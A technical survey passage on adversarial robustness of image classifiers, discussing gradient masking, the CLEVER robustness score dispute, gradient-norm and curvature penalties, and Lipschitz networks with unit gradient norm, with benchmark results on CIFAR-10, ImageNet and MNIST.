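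Results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the loss slope more gently. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. After a few epochs of training on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. An attack using only the gradient at the image had become almost as effective as one that computed 20 gradients along its path. This is what one would expect if the loss near each image had become nearly linear, but it cannot rule out gradient masking, because both attacks follow gradients.

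### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Methods that don't run an attack can also give misleading results when gradients are masked. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates f(x)/M, the distance within which no perturbation can change the label. M is the largest gradient norm of the margin in a ball around x. To estimate M, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, recorded the largest gradient norm in each batch, fitted a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima, and used that limit as the estimate.

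CLEVER is computed from logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't inflate it. On CIFAR-10, distillation modestly raised both the average ℓ₂ CLEVER score, from 0.072 to 0.130, and the distance to the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, from 0.195 to 0.285.

However, the estimate of M can be too low even when nobody has masked the gradients. A valid lower bound on the distance to the boundary cannot exceed the length of any successful perturbation. CLEVER scores exceeded that length for at most 4% of the images on two ImageNet networks. On a third, Inception-v3, they exceeded it for 15 to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, although Weng and colleagues found that the excess was fairly small.

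Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a counterexample in which a staircase function with 255 steps rounds every pixel before it enters a vulnerable network. The network works as before, apart from the loss of precision, but the gradient is zero at almost every point. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

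CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will probably miss them all. With 784 pixels and 512,000 samples, there are about 400 million chances to hit a ramp, so a ramp can take up no more than about a billionth of each step. Over most of the pixel range, single precision cannot resolve a ramp that narrow, so it becomes a jump again.

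Goodfellow's more general objection is that every non-constant function on a computer changes in jumps, and a saturated sigmoid unit may have a computed slope of exactly zero. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intend the CLEVER score for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore apply BPDA to a staircase function. They add that using class scores avoids saturation at the output, and that random sampling is likely to escape small regions with masked gradients.

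With BPDA, two transformations that mask gradients no longer inflated the score of an ImageNet network. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with pixels rounded to three bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

The reply handles the staircase if the user knows about it, but it doesn't address silent failures. A saturated unit in a hidden layer can flatten the scores themselves, and the random samples may all fall in the same flat region.

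With BPDA, the score also describes the network without its rounding step, which can be more robust than the full network. Rounding to three bits turns a pixel value of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one level can become a change of 32. The substitute gradient does not reflect this jump.

The same paper proposes a second score, which uses the gradient norm g at x and the largest curvature L in the ball. It estimates the radius

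(√(g² + 2Lf(x)) − g) / L.

For tanh(1000x) at x = 0.01, L is about 770,000 and the formula gives 0.0016, which is below the true distance of 0.01. The tiny slope at x doesn't distort this result as it does the margin ratio. But L also has to be estimated from samples, and if they all lay on the plateau, the estimate would be almost zero.

### What follows when the bound fails

The distance theorem shows that a lower bound on the gradient norm makes a network vulnerable where the margin is small. Its contrapositive is that, for a smooth margin function f, if no perturbation of length r or less changes the label at x, the gradient norm must fall below f(x)/r somewhere within distance r of x.

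Robustness requires the gradient to be small relative to the margin at some input, but a small gradient does not guarantee robustness. Networks with thermometer encoding have a zero gradient almost everywhere, yet without adversarial training they had 0% accuracy under attack.

Some proofs of vulnerability don't use gradients. The volume argument for a ball shows that one fixed perturbation can move nearly all the inputs out of it. Dohmatob and colleagues extend this argument to any closed and bounded decision region using the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality. The inequality implies that a region shifted by a random vector from a small ball overlaps the original region, on average, no more than a ball of the same volume would overlap its own shifted copy. If the inputs are spread uniformly over the region, a single random perturbation changes the classification of nearly all of them,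 and it can be about √d times shorter than a typical input.

The attacker needs no information about the classifier, and the conclusion holds whatever the gradient is. For example, it holds when f is 1 inside the region and −1 outside, which makes the gradient zero wherever it exists.

The result depends on an assumption about the data. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that it would still hold under a weaker one, that the density of the inputs stays above some positive number throughout the decision region. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy even the weaker assumption, since most points in a decision region look like noise.

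## Experiments that change the gradient norm on purpose

Measurements on trained networks can show that large gradients and vulnerability occur together, but not that one causes the other. To test causation, researchers have changed the gradient norm deliberately. Most add a penalty to the training loss to shrink the gradient, then attack the resulting network. Others build networks whose gradient norm is fixed at 1.

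### Penalizing the gradient norm

The penalty is older than research on adversarial examples in neural networks. In 1991, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalized the squared norm of the loss gradient so that networks would do better on new data. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the same penalty as a defence against adversarial examples in 2018. Finlay and Oberman, who recount this history, train networks to minimize the average of

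L + (λ/2)‖∇L‖²,

where L is the loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the dual of the attacker's.

They derive the penalty from adversarial training. Suppose the attacker may choose a perturbation of any length s, but pays s²/(2δ) for it. If the curvature of the loss is at most C, the perturbation raises the loss by at most ‖∇L‖s + Cs²/2. Subtracting the cost and maximizing over s shows that the attacker gains at most

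δ‖∇L‖² / (2(1 − δC)),

as long as δC < 1. This equals the penalty with λ = δ/(1 − δC). For δ = 0.1, the required λ is 0.1 if the loss is linear and 0.2 if C = 5, and it grows without limit as C approaches 10. A gradient penalty therefore only guarantees protection if the curvature is small too.

To train with the penalty, one has to differentiate ‖∇L‖² with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun did this by double backpropagation, which runs backpropagation a second time through the calculation of the input gradient. Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a finite difference:

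‖∇L(x)‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²,

where d is the unit vector along the gradient and h = 0.01. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster. It also changes the penalty slightly. If the loss has curvature ν along d, the quotient is ‖∇L‖ + νh/2, so training reduces curvature as well. Finlay and Oberman see this as an advantage, but it means that their experiments don't change the gradient norm alone.

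They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD and three attacks that can get around masked gradients, one of which uses no gradients. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found. PGD found it for most images but not for a significant share, so using PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 1.1% to 41.3%. Adversarial training at the same limit reached 54.0%, with lower accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training at 2/255 beat the penalty on all three measures, although it took twice as long:

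| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

On ImageNet, a penalty on the squared ℓ₂ norm of the input gradient raised the average ℓ₂ distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75. The penalty gave much less protection against ℓ∞ attacks: under attacks of size 8/255, the true class was among the network's top five for only 4.1% of images.

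Finlay and Oberman stress that a smaller gradient does not improve robustness if the loss gap, the rise in loss needed to flip the label, shrinks in proportion. For example, the two-class network with a linear score, a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of norm 2 has its decision boundary at a distance of 5. If the scores are divided by a temperature of 100 before the softmax, the two probabilities differ by 0.05, and the gradient of that difference has norm 0.01. At a temperature of 1,000, both numbers are ten times smaller, but the distance is still 5. The ordinary part of the training loss rises as the gap shrinks, so it discourages reducing the gradient this way.

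Penalizing the gradient at the training images also does not constrain the gradient between them. Lipschitz regularization of the loss, which Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi studied in 2018, targets the largest gradient norm instead of the average. Yang and colleagues' ensembles were far more robust when they penalized the largest gradient found near each training image instead of the gradient at the image itself.

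### ImageNet and smooth activations

For several years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that the activation function was largely responsible. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, on ImageNet while penalizing the ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

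They then changed only the activation function in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. With ReLU, the penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. With GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, accuracy was 30.0% under attack and 60.3% on clean inputs. Switching from ReLU to GeLU in adversarially trained networks raised accuracy under attack by only one percentage point.

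Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent may fail to reduce a penalty on the gradient's norm. Earlier penalties may therefore have worked poorly because the optimization failed, rather than because gradients are only weakly linked to robustness. However, Finlay and Oberman did get useful robustness from ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. They approximated the gradient norm with a finite difference, which may have helped because it compares the loss at two points and so includes the effect of units that switch between them.

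AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the ImageNet result. As a further check, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues increased the attacker's budget and found that accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

Their measurements also include a clear case of misleading gradients in an ordinary ResNet-50. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images. The ℓ₁ norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the others. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the images that withstood PGD were not robust.

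In robust networks, the gradient of a class score tends to be large along the edges in the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align these gradients with image edges, without penalizing their norm, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 35.0%. This suggests that a network can become robust without a norm penalty. The norm may still matter, though, because aligning the gradients may also have shrunk them.

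### Reducing curvature instead

Adversarial training also lowers the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether this causes the robustness or is only a by-product. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), fine-tunes an ordinary network with the penalty

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where z is the unit vector along the signs of the loss gradient. The penalty is zero for any linear loss, however steep, so it does not target the gradient norm directly.

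They motivate it with bounds on the distance r to the boundary. Let c be the rise in loss that flips the label, g the norm of the loss gradient, ν the largest curvature, and g_u the size of the gradient's component along the direction of largest curvature. If the loss near x is quadratic, then

(√(g² + 2νc) − g)/ν ≤ r ≤ (√(g_u² + 2νc) − g_u)/ν.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

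With c = 0.5, the lower bound on the distance is:

| Gradient norm g | Curvature ν | Lower bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

Cutting either quantity to a tenth raises the guaranteed distance by about half, while cutting both more than quadruples it. If an experiment reduces both at once, we can't attribute the gain to either one alone.

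CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE raised accuracy at 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The curvature of the loss was very similar after CURE and after adversarial fine-tuning.

To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a larger network with more PGD steps. Its accuracy barely fell, from 41.4% with 20 steps to 41.1% with 100. SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, was slightly weaker than PGD and left accuracy at 44.5%. They conclude that lower curvature is a main reason adversarial training works, rather than a by-product.

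This conclusion is too strong if it means that the gradient played no part, because the curvature of the loss depends on the margin gradient. For a two-class network with a linear score, let q be the probability of the wrong class. The loss gradient then has norm q‖∇f‖, and the largest curvature of the loss is

q(1 − q)‖∇f‖².

Even if the margin function has no curvature, halving its gradient while keeping the margin the same cuts the loss curvature to a quarter and doubles the distance to the boundary. CURE could therefore have worked partly by reducing the margin gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked the curvature during fine-tuning but not the gradient norm, so their results don't show whether it did.

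### Changes in confidence and accuracy

A penalty on the loss gradient can also fall because the network becomes more confident. In the linear two-class example, doubling every score raises the margin from 10 to 20 and cuts the loss gradient from 0.00009 to less than 0.00000001 without moving the boundary. Higher confidence shrinks the loss gradient this way only at images the network classifies correctly. At a misclassified image, the wrong class has probability at least one half, so the margin gradient is at most twice the loss gradient.

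Misclassified images therefore help separate the two effects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that almost all of their adversarially trained network's loss gradients at these images were large, whereas the penalized network had many more small ones. This suggests that the penalty did flatten the differences between scores. The evidence is not conclusive, because with 1,000 classes the terms of the loss gradient can also cancel and make it small.

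Accuracy on clean images fell in every experiment:

| Method | Data and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.6% → 91.0% | 1.1% → 41.3% |
| Gradient penalty, smooth activations | ImageNet, 4/255 | 84.2% → 77.8% | 0.0% → 51.6% |
| Alignment with image edges | ImageNet, 4/255 | 84.2% → 76.8% | 0.0% → 35.0% |
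| CURE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.9% → 81.2% | 0.0% → 36.3% |

Lost accuracy matters because a less accurate network may respond to fewer features of the image. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same label has no adversarial examples, but it would score only about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The accuracies under attack in the table are far higher, so the penalties must have done something more useful than push the networks toward a constant label. A cleaner test would include a second network that loses as much clean accuracy but keeps large gradients.

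Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 51.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The experiments support the claim that reducing the gradient, together with the other changes the penalty causes, reduces vulnerability. They don't show how much of the improvement would remain if margins, curvature and accuracy stayed fixed.

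### A penalty that needs no input gradient

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, train ReLU networks to resist small perturbations without ever computing a derivative with respect to the input. They start from an exact way to rewrite ReLU. If z is the vector of inputs to a layer's units and |z| the vector of their absolute values, then

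ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. (If no entry of z is negative, v can be set to zero.) For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and the result is (3, 0). Applying this at every layer splits the network into a fixed affine map plus a correction that depends on the input. The rank of the correction is at most the number of ReLU layers.

For Johnson and Rim's MNIST network, this gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. AutoAttack flipped the network's correct answer for 28.0% of the test images, using perturbations up to a tenth as long as the image. When Johnson and Rim removed the perturbations' components along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing the components along seven random directions instead reduced it only to 25.4%.

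One training method takes the change that ReLU makes at each layer, ReLU(z) − z, and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. It then adds a random multiple of the result to the network's scores and penalizes any move away from the predicted label. An epoch requires about as much computation as one of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps.

The method matches 3-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. But the ordinary network is hardly vulnerable in that range:

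| Perturbation, share of image length | Ordinary training | Householder method | 3-step adversarial training | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The results at larger perturbations are better evidence that the method works, although it does worse than adversarial training at those sizes. Johnson and Rim expect this, because the directions describe the network only near the original image. They also checked for masking by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, which were less effective than direct attacks. All their results are for MNIST, and they don't claim that the range carries over to larger images.

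The expansion reproduces the network's output at x, but generally not its gradient. For z = (3, −4, −1), ReLU blocks changes to both negative entries, whereas I − vvᵀ with v held fixed blocks only changes along (0, 4, 1) and lets those along (0, 1, −4) through. The experiment therefore shows that a defence doesn't have to compute input gradients, but not that robustness improved without a change in the gradient norm.

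### Networks whose gradient norm is 1

The architecture, rather than a penalty, can fix the gradient norm. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each weight matrix, which preserves the gradient's norm if the matrix's rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Every weight matrix can meet this condition only if no layer is wider than the one before it.

ReLU would still shrink the gradient by switching units off. GroupSort, an activation that Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by sorting the values within small groups of units. Sorting reorders the entries of the gradient without changing its length. If the weight vector of a single output also has length 1, the gradient norm is exactly 1 wherever no two values in a group are tied.

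*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² keeps them close to orthogonal. An exact method learns an unrestricted square matrix θ and sets the weight matrix to exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. Other methods restrict the optimizer's steps so that the weight matrices stay orthogonal.

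If f is smooth and its gradient norm is 1 throughout the relevant region, β and M are both 1, so the two distance bounds coincide and the distance to the boundary is exactly f(x). An input with a margin of 3 is then safe from every perturbation shorter than 3, even though the network satisfies a gradient-norm lower bound of 1. Scaling up f raises this lower bound and the margin by the same factor, so a network can have an arbitrarily large gradient norm and still be robust if the margin is large enough.

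*Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier a signed distance classifier if its output equals this distance, with the sign giving the class. It proposes an architecture, the unitary-gradient network, and reports experiments in which the network approximates such a classifier. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to detecting unusual inputs, using networks that approximate the distance to the edge of the region that normal data occupy.

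A network can have gradient norm 1 at almost every input and still have a margin that differs from the distance to the decision boundary. For example, a GroupSort network can compute |x| + 1, which has no decision boundary, by sorting x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracting the smaller from the larger, dividing by √2 and adding 1. The gradient norm is 1 everywhere except at x = 0, where the descent stops. The signed distance to a boundary can also have kinks, at inputs with two nearest boundary points, but it still falls at rate 1 along a path from such an input to either of those points.

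A continuously differentiable function whose gradient norm is 1 on the whole input space must be linear plus a constant. A network with a curved boundary must therefore have kinks or places where the norm differs from 1. A Lipschitz constant of 1 still guarantees that the boundary is at least f(x) away, even without the upper bound on that distance.

With several classes, the guarantee is the margin divided by √2, because the difference between two scores can change faster than either score. Some methods divide a weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. Brau and colleagues warn in their tutorial that a common way of computing this estimate gives too small a value. The network's Lipschitz constant may then exceed 1, and the certified distance may be too large.

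A network with a gradient norm of 1 can still have tiny margins, so limiting the gradient is not enough to make it usefully robust. Training therefore uses losses that favor large margins, such as one that is zero only when the margin exceeds √2 times the desired distance. The tutorial compares a network trained this way with an ordinary ResNet-56 at one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. The other network's margin is only 0.34, about 30 times smaller, but its boundary is certified to be at least about 0.24 away, more than three times as far as the ResNet's.
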